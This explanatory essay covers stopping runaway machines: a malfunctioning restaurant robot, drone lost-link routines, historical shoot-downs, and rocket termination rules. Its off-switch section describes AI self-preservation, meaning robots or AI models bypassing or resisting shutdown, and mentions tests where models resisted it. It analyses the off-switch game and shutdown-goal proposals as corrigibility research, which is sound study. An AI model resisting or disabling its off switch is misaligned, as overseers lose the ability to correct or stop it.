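The other robot was an entertainer at a branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, in Cupertino, California. It began to dance beside a table, hit it, and scattered chopsticks and sauces. The video went viral in March 2026, but *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026), published on 18 March, says the incident had happened a few weeks earlier.

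Staff at a Cupertino restaurant grabbed a dancing robot that had malfunctioned and was scattering tableware. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes an employee holding the robot with one hand while apparently searching an app on her phone for the controls, and two colleagues coming to help. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts in Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) says that someone repeatedly tried to shut the robot down through the app. It carried on for another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

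Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", as quoted by ThePrint. The company said staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the lack of space affected its movement. Employees told the Mercury News that a colleague had also started the high-energy dance by accident, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026).

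Haidilao is probably right that the robot did not malfunction. It performed a dance that somebody had selected, in a space too small for it, and that is an operator's mistake. The claim that it was "not out of control" is harder to accept, because three people wanted to stop the robot and for about a minute could not. During that time they did not have positive control, even if the robot was following its program.

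A viewer on Reddit asked Jacobs's question: why was there no big red button on the robot's back? In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran's main complaint is that the button was missing. A button would have helped, but on a standing robot it should trigger a controlled crouch rather than cut the power. Three people had their arms around this robot, and a sudden loss of power could have dropped it on them. Keeping the robot further from the tables would also have helped, and costs nothing. ABC7 News reported that the robot was back at work, dancing more slowly and giving visitors high-fives.

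### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Engineers are writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the proposal for it, one existing standard covers driverless trucks but excludes self-balancing machines, and the main standard for industrial robots does not deal with the risks of robots moving about.

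The standard was still a working draft in June 2025. A year later it had reached consultation as a committee draft, with wider votes still to come. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). If the group keeps to it, the standard will appear around mid-2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

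ISO 25785-1 would not apply to the restaurant in Cupertino even once it is finished, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's remote control. For robots among the public, ISO points to ISO 13482, its standard on service robots, whose second edition was in its approval phase in June 2026.

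### Drones that lose contact, and fleets that must all stop

A drone that shuts down in the air will fall, so designers decide in advance what it should do when it loses its link. It can circle, return or land. Circling (or hovering, for a drone with rotors) keeps it in a known place and gives the crew time to restore the connection, but uses up fuel. Returning brings the drone back to its owners if its navigation still works, which is doubtful when someone is jamming satellite positioning as well as the radio. Landing on the spot ends the flight soonest and works well over a field, but over a motorway it could cause a serious accident.

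Drones that lose their control link often combine hovering, returning home and landing, and the order matters. A small drone 4 km from home with 9 minutes of battery left needs 6 minutes 40 seconds to get back at 10 m/s. If it first hovers for 3 minutes in case the link recovers, it will come down short of home. It will also come down short if it sets off at once into a 4 m/s headwind, because the journey then takes about 11 minutes. A good program keeps checking whether home is still within range and picks somewhere safe to land if it is not.

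The crew need to know this program by heart so that they can check the drone's path against it. If the drone departs from the program, as the Reaper did in 2009, they have few options short of flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight.

A company that runs forty ground delivery robots will want one command that stops them all. This is the right tool when a faulty update or a hijacker has affected the whole fleet and there is no time to find out which robots are safe. But if all forty stop at once, one may be on a level crossing and another may be blocking the doors of a fire station. It would be better for each robot to finish crossing before it stops, although that relies on the suspect software.

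Robots that are out of contact will not receive the stop command. The company can stop these too by giving every robot permission to operate that expires within minutes unless the server renews it, but then a server crash will also stop the fleet. Anyone who breaks into the console can stop every robot or, worse, cancel a stop, so the company should keep a separate way to send the stop command.

### Would a robot leave its off switch alone?

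*Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (ChinaTechNews, September 2026) describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences robot that kicked a remote out of an engineer's hand during a test. The researchers had meant the robot to mimic human movements, and it seems to have malfunctioned. There is no sign that it was aiming at the remote.

A more capable robot could have a reason to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It doesn't need to fear death to avoid the off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In tests, some AI models have already resisted being shut down.

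Russell and three colleagues worked out when a robot would have the opposite incentive (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). *The Off-Switch Game* describes a hypothetical robot whose goal is to do what is good for a human, but which is unsure what that is. When considering an action, the robot can go ahead and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

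Suppose the delivery robot could take a short cut through a garden. The short cut is worth +10 if the owner doesn't mind and −20 if she does, and the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that she doesn't mind. Being switched off is worth 0.

- Go ahead: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a rational human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot does best by waiting because the human knows whether the short cut is fine. She lets the robot take it when it is and stops the robot when it isn't, so the off switch leads to better outcomes by the robot's own standards.

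This robot would not have gone ahead anyway, since −2 is worse than 0. But waiting is also better for a more confident robot. At a probability of 0.8, going ahead is worth +4 and waiting is worth +8. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is better unless the robot is certain, and even then it is no worse.

People do not always decide correctly. If the human makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, and *p* is the robot's probability that the action is good, waiting is worth:

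10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*

The robot should stop waiting once this falls below its next best option.

| Robot's probability that the short cut is fine | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | +4 | +8 | 33% | Goes ahead |
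| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% | Goes ahead |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% | Goes ahead |

A robot that is 99% sure that it is right will override anyone who errs more than one time in fifty. That may be fine if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to nursery and should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is 99% sure and wrong is more worrying, because it will resist the correction it needs. Making robots extremely unsure of everything would not solve the problem, because they would be of little use.

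The paper uses a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the value of the action is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how closely the human's decisions follow the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when Δ is positive. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty about the action's value and falls as its opinion of the action gets stronger. If the human's decisions are unrelated to that value, E[π′] is zero and being switched off gives the robot no information about the action.

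Researchers still disagree about how to model a human who makes bad decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier version of the game that treated an irrational human as someone trying to make things as bad as possible for herself, which almost nobody does.

The result can also fail when the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues found that the result can also fail when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't.

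In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code never runs, the payoff is 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
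| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing has an average payoff of −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so here the AI benefits a rational human by bypassing her.

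The obvious remedy is for the AI to say which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the side that then knows more can safely decide. But partial remedies can backfire. In some cases, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. Telling people a bit more about what a robot is doing is still sensible, but it may not make the robot easier to stop.

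This assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human and treats her decisions as evidence about what is good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent that regards its goal as settled. Such an agent sees a human reaching for the switch only as an obstacle, so the argument for waiting no longer applies.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the unusual idea of giving an AI the main goal of being switched off. Its designers would make this goal hard to achieve, so that a weak system would get on with its work and an unexpectedly powerful one would shut itself down. Conitzer warns that the AI could blow up the world to make sure that it is off, or first build other powerful AIs to check that it has succeeded.

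A simpler precaution for robots is to keep the planning software disconnected from the emergency stop circuit, so that the software can't disable the circuit, whatever its goals are. The software can still move the robot out of reach, which is a good reason to have a wireless stop too.

### What European law requires

The EU has two laws that deal with stopping a machine, and neither is fully in force. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, these people must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe state is the difficult part for a humanoid, because it could fall on someone when it stops.

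These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that come under certain EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. A dancing robot is not high-risk just because it contains AI.

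The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop on most machines, with exemptions much like those in ISO 13850. It keeps the Directive's rule that remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically if no validation signal, or heartbeat, arrives within a specified time. For autonomous mobile machines, it adds a requirement for a supervisory function, where relevant, that lets a person stop the machine from a distance or move it to a safe position.

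## Shooting down a runaway aircraft

A drone that stops responding to commands in mid-air may fly on until its fuel runs out, and nobody can reach it to cut the power by hand. If its lost-link routine also fails, the people responsible can keep trying to regain contact, let it come down by itself, or shoot it down. Shooting it down gives them some control over when and where the flight ends, but it drops wreckage on whatever is below and usually makes the aircraft impossible to recover.

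Officers and ministers deciding whether to shoot down a runaway aircraft have to consider whether it is armed, where it is heading, whether anyone can regain control and where the debris would fall. The weapons and heading determine how much harm the aircraft could do if left alone, and the chance of regaining control determines whether waiting is worthwhile. Shooting it down could also cause harm, and in the earliest of these cases the shooting did far more damage than the aircraft.

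### 208 rockets over California

At 11.34 a.m. on 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Grumman Hellcat from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles. The Navy had converted this wartime fighter to fly by radio control and planned to use it as the target in a missile test over the Pacific. When controllers tried to steer it towards the test area, it did not respond, and it climbed and turned left towards Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' ‘Battle of Palmdale’ gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a failed receiver in the aircraft. Nobody seems to have established which had failed.

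The Hellcat carried no weapons, but a full-sized aircraft with fuel on board can kill people wherever it comes down. The Navy asked the Air Force for help, and two F-89D Scorpion jets took off from a base five miles away with orders to destroy the Hellcat. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* names the officer who gave the order or mentions any attempt to regain control beyond the first radio commands.

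The crews followed the drone as it circled, waiting for it to reach thinly populated country before firing. The Scorpions had no guns, only 104 small unguided rockets each, which an automatic system was supposed to fire at the right moment. A design fault stopped this system from firing while the jet was turning, and the drone was turning almost all the time. When it headed for Los Angeles again, the crews switched to manual firing. According to The X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, they had to aim without gun sights, which the Air Force had removed a month earlier because an automatic system did not seem to need them.

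Each jet fired 42 rockets, then 32, then 30. All 208 missed.

The rockets came down across northern Los Angeles County. The three largest fires burned a total of 600 acres, according to newspaper figures from the time reproduced by the U.S. Naval Institute, and one came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. In Palmdale, a fragment broke Edna Carlson's front window, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and landed in a kitchen cupboard while she was at home with her six-year-old son. Another rocket burst in front of a car that 17-year-old Larry Kempton was driving with his mother beside him, and shredded a tyre. The rockets injured nobody. The drone then ran out of fuel, cut through some power lines and crashed in empty desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport.

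Peter Merlin, the NASA archivist who found the crash site with a fellow X-Hunter in 1997, defends the decision to shoot. He told a local newspaper that the Navy could not know the drone would miss every home and business in Los Angeles. This is a good argument for sending the jets, but a weaker one for continuing to fire after the first 84 rockets had missed. By then the crews knew how badly they were aiming, and the remaining salvoes fell on the kind of people they were trying to protect.

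### Two lost-link routines that failed

The Air Force did better with the MQ-9 Reaper that it shot down over northern Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. This aircraft was armed and heading for Tajikistan. Its operators tried repeatedly to regain control, and Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told Air & Space Magazine that the order to fire came only after "exhausting all options". U.S. Air Forces Central's official statement, *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), does not identify who gave the order. An F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, and the Reaper hit a mountainside in a remote area. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damaged property.

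Almost a year later, WikiLeaks published a large collection of Pentagon documents containing information missing from the statement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* summarises what the New York Times found in them. The missile knocked out the Reaper's engine, and the controller, "having regained control at the last minute", deliberately steered the aircraft into the mountain.

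If the link came back before the missile struck, the crew might have been able to fly the Reaper home, and the missile destroyed a working aircraft. If it came back afterwards, the shot was justified by what everyone knew at the time, and the controller only chose where the wreck would fall. The magazine's account puts the missile first, which suggests that control returned after the hit, but its wording would also fit a link that came back moments earlier. The account is based on a newspaper's summary of the log, so it cannot establish the order of events seconds apart. It is physically plausible, because a Reaper can glide without its engine, and in 2025 a crew steered one that way for nearly ten minutes.

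U.S. Air Forces Central gave the border as the reason for shooting down the Reaper and did not mention its weapons. Others wondered about the secrets on board. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) noted that operators can wipe a Reaper's data remotely, but that this might not work once the link is lost.

Waiting could have meant losing track of the aircraft. Four months earlier, on 13 May 2009, a smaller drone, a Predator, lost contact with its ground station and never returned to base. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) says that it presumably crashed, but that nobody had located the site. A missing drone may be tolerable inside a war zone, but an armed one that comes down in a neutral country also creates a diplomatic problem.

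Less than a year after the Reaper was lost, a US Navy helicopter drone failed in a similar way near Washington. On 2 August 2010 operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal. It should have flown back to base by itself, but instead it flew 23 miles north-west and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The aircraft was "apparently unarmed", according to ASIS's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011).

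The cause was a software flaw combined with bad timing. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the aircraft dropped the routine and carried on. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air-traffic control, still sent the code for lost communications, so the controllers knew what kind of problem they had.

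In AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was in charge of US air defence, said his commanders could let the Fire Scout helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or shoot it down, preferably not over a populated area. They were about to send F-16s to intercept it when the operators moved to a second ground control station, restored the link and landed the aircraft. Winnefeld said the military had reviewed its options but was "not close" to shooting.

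The commanders had enough time to try a second control station and still send the jets if that failed. AFP reported that the Fire Scout was without control for 20 minutes, and ASIS reported roughly 30. It flew 23 miles in that time, so its average speed was between 46 and 69 miles an hour. It never came closer than 40 miles to the capital, and even at the higher speed it would have needed another 35 minutes to get there.

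Both aircraft failed to follow their lost-link routines. The Fire Scout survived because its operators found another way to contact it before it reached anywhere important. The Reaper was shot down because it was close to the border and its operators, as far as they knew, had no way left to contact it.

### Keeping an aircraft out of enemy hands

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter jet shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone of more than 20 tonnes, near the Ukrainian city of Kostyantynivka. Videos from the ground show two vapour trails and a streak of smoke running from the rear aircraft to the one in front. Photographs of the wreck confirmed that the target was an S-70, according to The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024). Most of its sources thought the jet was a Su-57, Russia's stealth fighter, but the type of missile was unclear.

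The Russians' reason for shooting remains unconfirmed. Neither Moscow nor Kyiv commented officially in the days that followed.

The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* quotes analysts who thought that the Russians had probably lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* reports that Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials, who said that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort shot it down for safety reasons. But the wreck contained munitions, including what looked like part of a glide bomb, which Jennings takes as a sign that the flight was a combat mission. Russia could also have been testing the drone in combat.

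The safety explanation makes more sense if it means the escort pilot's safety, since both aircraft were flying into Ukrainian air defences. The Aviationist quotes a Telegram channel with close ties to Russian aircrews, which remarked that Russia could have lost the Su-57 too. The explanation is hard to accept if it means the safety of people on the ground, because the drone came down in territory Ukrainian forces held. The BBC suggests that the pilot may have been trying to restore contact with the drone before shooting it down. It cites Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, who thought the jet might have been relaying signals from a ground base to the drone.

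The BBC's report assumes that the Russians fired to keep the drone from the Ukrainians. If so, they only partly succeeded. Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreck, and Khrapchynskyi could tell from photographs alone that the round engine nozzle and the many rivets would make the drone easier to detect on radar. Still, the Ukrainians would have learned much more from an Okhotnik that landed intact.

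In August 2025, the United States destroyed one of its own Reaper drones to protect its technology, which was easier because the drone was already on the ground. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) summarises the Air Force's accident report. A damaged wire shut down the $23 million drone's fuel system during a 19-hour mission, and the engine stopped. The crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart it, glided the drone for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing that buckled the landing gear.

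The aircraft was under positive control throughout, so it was not a runaway. US forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest where it lay. The report does not say which country the wreck was in, who gave the order or how they destroyed it, though White notes that US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy. Another US Air Force accident notice, about a Predator that crashed with a Hellfire missile on board, says that friendly ground forces destroyed the remains.

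Destroying an aircraft on the ground avoids most of the difficulty of shooting it down. The aircraft is no longer flying, and people can clear the area and remove valuable parts first. In this case, it also destroyed most of the physical evidence, though investigators still identified the wire as the likely cause.

### Stray drones over Turkey and the Baltic states

A drone's owner can try to regain control of it, but a country that finds somebody else's drone in its airspace has no control link to restore, and often doesn't know whose drone it is or what it carries.

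A runaway drone approached Turkey from the Black Sea on 15 December 2025. The defence ministry's account, reported in *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025), is mostly about how hard the drone was to detect. It was small, reflected little radar and gave poor readings for height and speed, so the military combined several kinds of sensor to confirm its track. F-16s took off to identify and follow it, and Turkish forces then shot it down. The ministry said it had taken civilian air traffic into account and chosen the most cautious method available.

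The ministry did not disclose the weapon or where the drone was shot down, and a Turkish defence website's claim that the weapon was a Sidewinder is unconfirmed. People in Elmadağ, about 30 kilometres east of Ankara, said they had heard an explosion in the air that evening. If that was the drone, it had flown a long way inland before it was destroyed. The ministry believed that it had broken into very small pieces over a wide area, which made it harder to recover. Without knowing who launched the drone, nobody can be sure that it was out of control rather than flying where someone had sent it.

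It is better understood why drones strayed into the Baltic states in 2026. Ukraine was attacking ports and other targets in north-western Russia, close to the borders of Estonia and Latvia, and Russia was jamming the drones' navigation. A drone that depends on satellite positioning can drift off course if it loses the signal or follows a false one.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a drone over southern Estonia. *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (AFP, 2026) calls it NATO's first interception of a foreign drone over a Baltic state since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Latvia had passed on a warning, and Estonian radar had also picked up the drone (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). The jet intercepted it over Lake Võrtsjärv, and debris fell near Põltsamaa, injuring no one.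 Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the jet fired because of the drone's trajectory (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia*). He thought the drone had most probably been heading for a Russian target, which suggests it was carrying explosives. Ukraine apologised.

In early May, two stray drones that Latvia had not shot down damaged four empty tanks at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The government's handling of stray drones caused a political crisis, in which the prime minister sacked her defence minister and then had to resign herself. On 8 June a French Rafale shot down a drone over eastern Latvia, after the authorities had told residents to take shelter. The new defence minister, Raimonds Bergmanis, said the decision was made after confirming that shooting it down would not endanger people or civilian infrastructure, according to The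 Insider's *NATO forces shoot down drone over Latvia for the first time*.

On 14 August NATO jets shot down another drone over eastern Latvia. Gulf News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* reports that this time a military spokeswoman could not say how close it had been to populated areas. The military blamed Russian electronic warfare for both drones, but at first did not say where either came from. Jamming is the most likely explanation, given where Ukraine's targets were, though officials published no evidence of it in these two cases.

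NATO jets often took off without shooting anything down. On 1 September, Estonia's air force detected about a dozen drones near the border. One flew towards the city of Narva and then turned back to Russia, and another entered south-eastern Estonia half an hour later. The jets did not open fire, and neither drone crashed in Estonia (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Later that month, *Nato jets battle Russian drones over Europe as eastern-flank incursions escalate* (YAC News, 2026) reported a first shoot-down over Lithuania, but YAC News is a small outlet and its report is not enough to confirm the case.

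Attempts to shoot down a drone can still fail, too. In November, jets tried twice to bring down a drone over Lithuania and failed both times (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). On 27 November, Latvia sent up an interceptor drone as well as jets after a brief incursion. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not say whether the intruder had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

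### What decided each case

| Aircraft | Armed? | Where was it heading? | Could control be regained? | Where did it come down? | What seems to have decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat, 1956 | No | Los Angeles, on and off | Radio commands failed | Empty desert, after all the rockets missed | The danger to the city |
| Reaper, 2009 | Yes | Tajikistan | Not in time, as far as the crew knew | Remote mountainside | The border, once attempts to regain control had failed |
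| Fire Scout, 2010 | Apparently not | Washington | Yes, from a second station | It landed safely | Control returned |
| Okhotnik, 2024 | Yes | Further into Ukrainian-held territory | Unknown | Ukrainian-held territory | Unconfirmed, probably the risk of capture |
| Reaper on the ground, 2025 | Not stated | Nowhere | The crew never lost it | An undisclosed country | Protecting the technology |
| Drone over Turkey, 2025 | Unknown | Inland from the Black Sea | Not by Turkey | Undisclosed | The approach to Turkish airspace |
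| Drone over Estonia, May 2026 | Probably | Across southern Estonia | Not by Estonia | Near Põltsamaa | Its trajectory |
| Drone over Latvia, June 2026 | Unknown | Over eastern Latvia | Not by Latvia | Eastern Latvia | The incursion, once officials judged a shot safe |
| Drone over Latvia, August 2026 | Unknown | Over eastern Latvia | Not by Latvia | Eastern Latvia | The incursion |

The aircraft's heading mattered most often, and weapons mattered less than might be expected, at least in what officials said. The Air Force tried to destroy an unarmed Hellcat, and the official statement on the armed Reaper gave the border as the reason. This makes some sense, because a large aircraft is dangerous even without weapons, and a drone that nobody can command may never fire its missiles. But officials also have reasons not to draw attention to lost weapons, so they may have considered them without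 saying so.

The aircraft's heading also determines how long its owners can keep trying to restore the link. They have until it is about to reach a border, a city or an enemy, and it is sensible to have a jet in position before then. The Fire Scout's commanders had more than half an hour. The Baltic governments found this time harder to judge, because a drone with jammed navigation may change course at any moment, as the one near Narva did.

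The debris can set an earlier deadline. Wreckage keeps moving forwards as it falls. For an aircraft at height *h* and speed *v*, ignoring air resistance, a heavy piece lands ahead of the point of impact by:

distance = *v* × √(2*h* / *g*)

The jets over California caught up with the Hellcat at 30,000 feet, or about 9,100 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 m/s, with *g* at 9.8 m/s²:

distance = 100 × √(2 × 9,100 / 9.8) ≈ 100 × 43 = 4,300 m

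A pilot who wants an engine to land in empty country has to fire when the aircraft is still roughly four kilometres short of it. Air resistance shortens that distance for heavy pieces but makes light ones much less predictable. A loose panel that falls at 5 m/s takes half an hour to reach the ground, and a 10 m/s wind carries it 18 kilometres in that time. A missile that misses also falls to the ground. These risks are why Bergmanis's check in June was so important and the spokeswoman's answer in August was unsatisfying.

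These cases cannot show how often shooting is the right choice. Most of the explanations come from the people who made the decision or from their spokesmen, and a drone that regains its link after five minutes rarely makes the news.

None of these aircraft is known to have had aims of its own. The known or likely causes are a failed radio, a software flaw, a damaged wire and jamming. Nobody has publicly established why the 2009 Reaper stopped responding or what happened to the Okhotnik, but nothing suggests that either was following its own plan. A flight path can look deliberate when it isn't. The Hellcat, an old propeller fighter that had stopped responding to its radio, turned away from the open sea towards Los Angeles, flew off towards empty country, and turned back to the city before the jets could fire. They then fired 208 rockets at it, and all of them missed.

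A commander can answer the four questions without knowing whether the machine has a plan, but the answers would be less reliable if it did. The 2009 Reaper stayed on its course towards the border, which gave the Air Force time to bring it down over remote country. An aircraft that reacted to the fighter behind it could turn towards a town just as the pilot was about to fire.

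## Rules set in advance for destroying a machine in flight

Commanders improvised most of the decisions about runaway aircraft between 1956 and 2025 while the aircraft were in the air. At rocket ranges, the sites that launch and track rockets, the operator writes down before launch the conditions for destroying the rocket. During the flight, a person or a computer only has to check whether those conditions hold.

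The conditions mostly concern where the rocket is and where its wreckage would land, and hardly depend on why it left its course. A rocket with a broken fuel line and a rocket under a hijacker's control would both be destroyed for crossing the same line, so nobody has to make the diagnosis that is so difficult with a disobedient robot.

A rocket's flight termination system typically consists of explosives on the tanks and a device that sets them off. O'Callaghan explains in a 2023 article for the magazine Aerospace America that the explosion is meant to be nearly instantaneous, so that no largely intact rocket can come down on a populated area. An older compilation of regulations from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, also recognises systems that instead end a flight by cutting the engines' thrust.

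The current US rule is Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 450), which has covered all US commercial launch licensing since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026). *Safety Requirements*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), gives the text as it stood in August 2026.

### Limit lines

A limit line, or "flight safety limit" in Part 450, marks how far a rocket may stray before the operator must end the flight. In the simplest case it is a line on a map between the rocket's planned path and the places where people live. Engineers compare this line with the instantaneous impact point, where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment.

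For a rocket at height *h*, moving forwards at speed *v* and climbing at speed *u*, the impact point lies ahead by the following distance, if air resistance and the curve of the Earth are ignored:

distance = *v* × (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

Take an invented rocket 30 km up, moving forwards at 1,000 m/s and climbing at 500 m/s:

distance = 1,000 × (500 + √(500² + 2 × 9.8 × 30,000)) / 9.8 ≈ 144,000 m

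If the engines stopped now, the rocket would land 144 km ahead. If they fire for another five seconds and add 100 m/s of forward speed and 25 m/s of upward speed, the impact point moves about 27 km further on, although the rocket has travelled only about 5 km forwards. This is why the line has to be set well back from the town it protects. Part 450 requires the operator to allow for the delay between a violation and the system activating, and for uncertainty about how the debris will travel.

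The flight safety system must end a flight if the rocket crosses a limit, or if the tracking data becomes invalid and the rocket could go on to cross one. Drone crews who lose contact usually wait for the link to come back, but a rocket may reach a city before tracking returns. The system must also end the flight before the rocket gets into a condition that could disable the system.

Part 450 also requires limits that prevent a rocket from adding to the risk by flying on once it can no longer achieve a useful mission. The FAA does not count collecting data about the failure as a useful mission, even though engineers may want to keep the rocket flying for its measurements.

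Operators must also design the limits to avoid aborts that would put the public at more risk than letting the flight continue. The pilots who fired 208 rockets over California had no such rule.

Both kinds of mistake have happened. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket at an altitude of 224 km after losing contact with it. The company traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment. On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, and independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system but China chose not to use it, for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

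The Electron's owners lost a test rocket, but that loss is worth accepting for a rule that works when nobody knows what is happening. The Chinese decision is harder to judge, because an explosion so close to the ground might also have killed people, but the reason Eleazer gives for it is about property.

### How much risk the public may bear

Before a launch, the operator has to show that the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.0001. A casualty here means a death or a serious injury. The simplest version of the calculation multiplies three numbers:

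expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the area within which falling debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Suppose a rocket has a 0.1 probability of failing, its debris has a casualty area of 50 m² (0.00005 km²), and it would fall on countryside with 20 people per km²:

0.1 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.0001

This launch is exactly at the limit. Operators should expect one casualty in 10,000 launches like it. A real analysis adds up many such products, one for each way the rocket can fail and each place the pieces can land, and allows for people being indoors. A separate limit of one in a million applies to the risk to any individual member of the public, so an operator can't satisfy the rule by concentrating the danger on a few people.

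An average can hide a very unlikely but very large disaster. Part 450 therefore also uses the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens, regardless of how likely that failure is. That number determines what kind of termination system the rocket needs, unless the operator can show that the rocket is reliable enough to do without one.

| People per km² under the debris | Casualties expected if the rocket fails | Casualties expected per launch, at a 0.1 probability of failure | Termination system needed because of this failure |
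|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | None |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | One that meets the general standard for safety-critical systems |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 | A "highly reliable" one |

The launches in the lower two rows are 5 and 50 times over the per-launch limit. The termination system would have to bring them under the limit by ending the flight while the wreckage would still fall in a less populated area. The FAA used to require a highly reliable system on every guided expendable rocket, and *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort* describes the proposal to base the requirement on consequences instead.

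"Highly reliable" means that the onboard equipment and any ground equipment each have a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. To show that by testing alone, an engineer would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Destroying that many rockets isn't feasible, so operators have to rely heavily on analysis and component tests. The strength of this evidence depends on whether its assumptions about what the explosives will do to the rocket are correct.

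The limit applies to each flight, however many there are. The FAA expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If each were at the limit, they would cause one casualty a year on average. Most flights are presumably safer than that.

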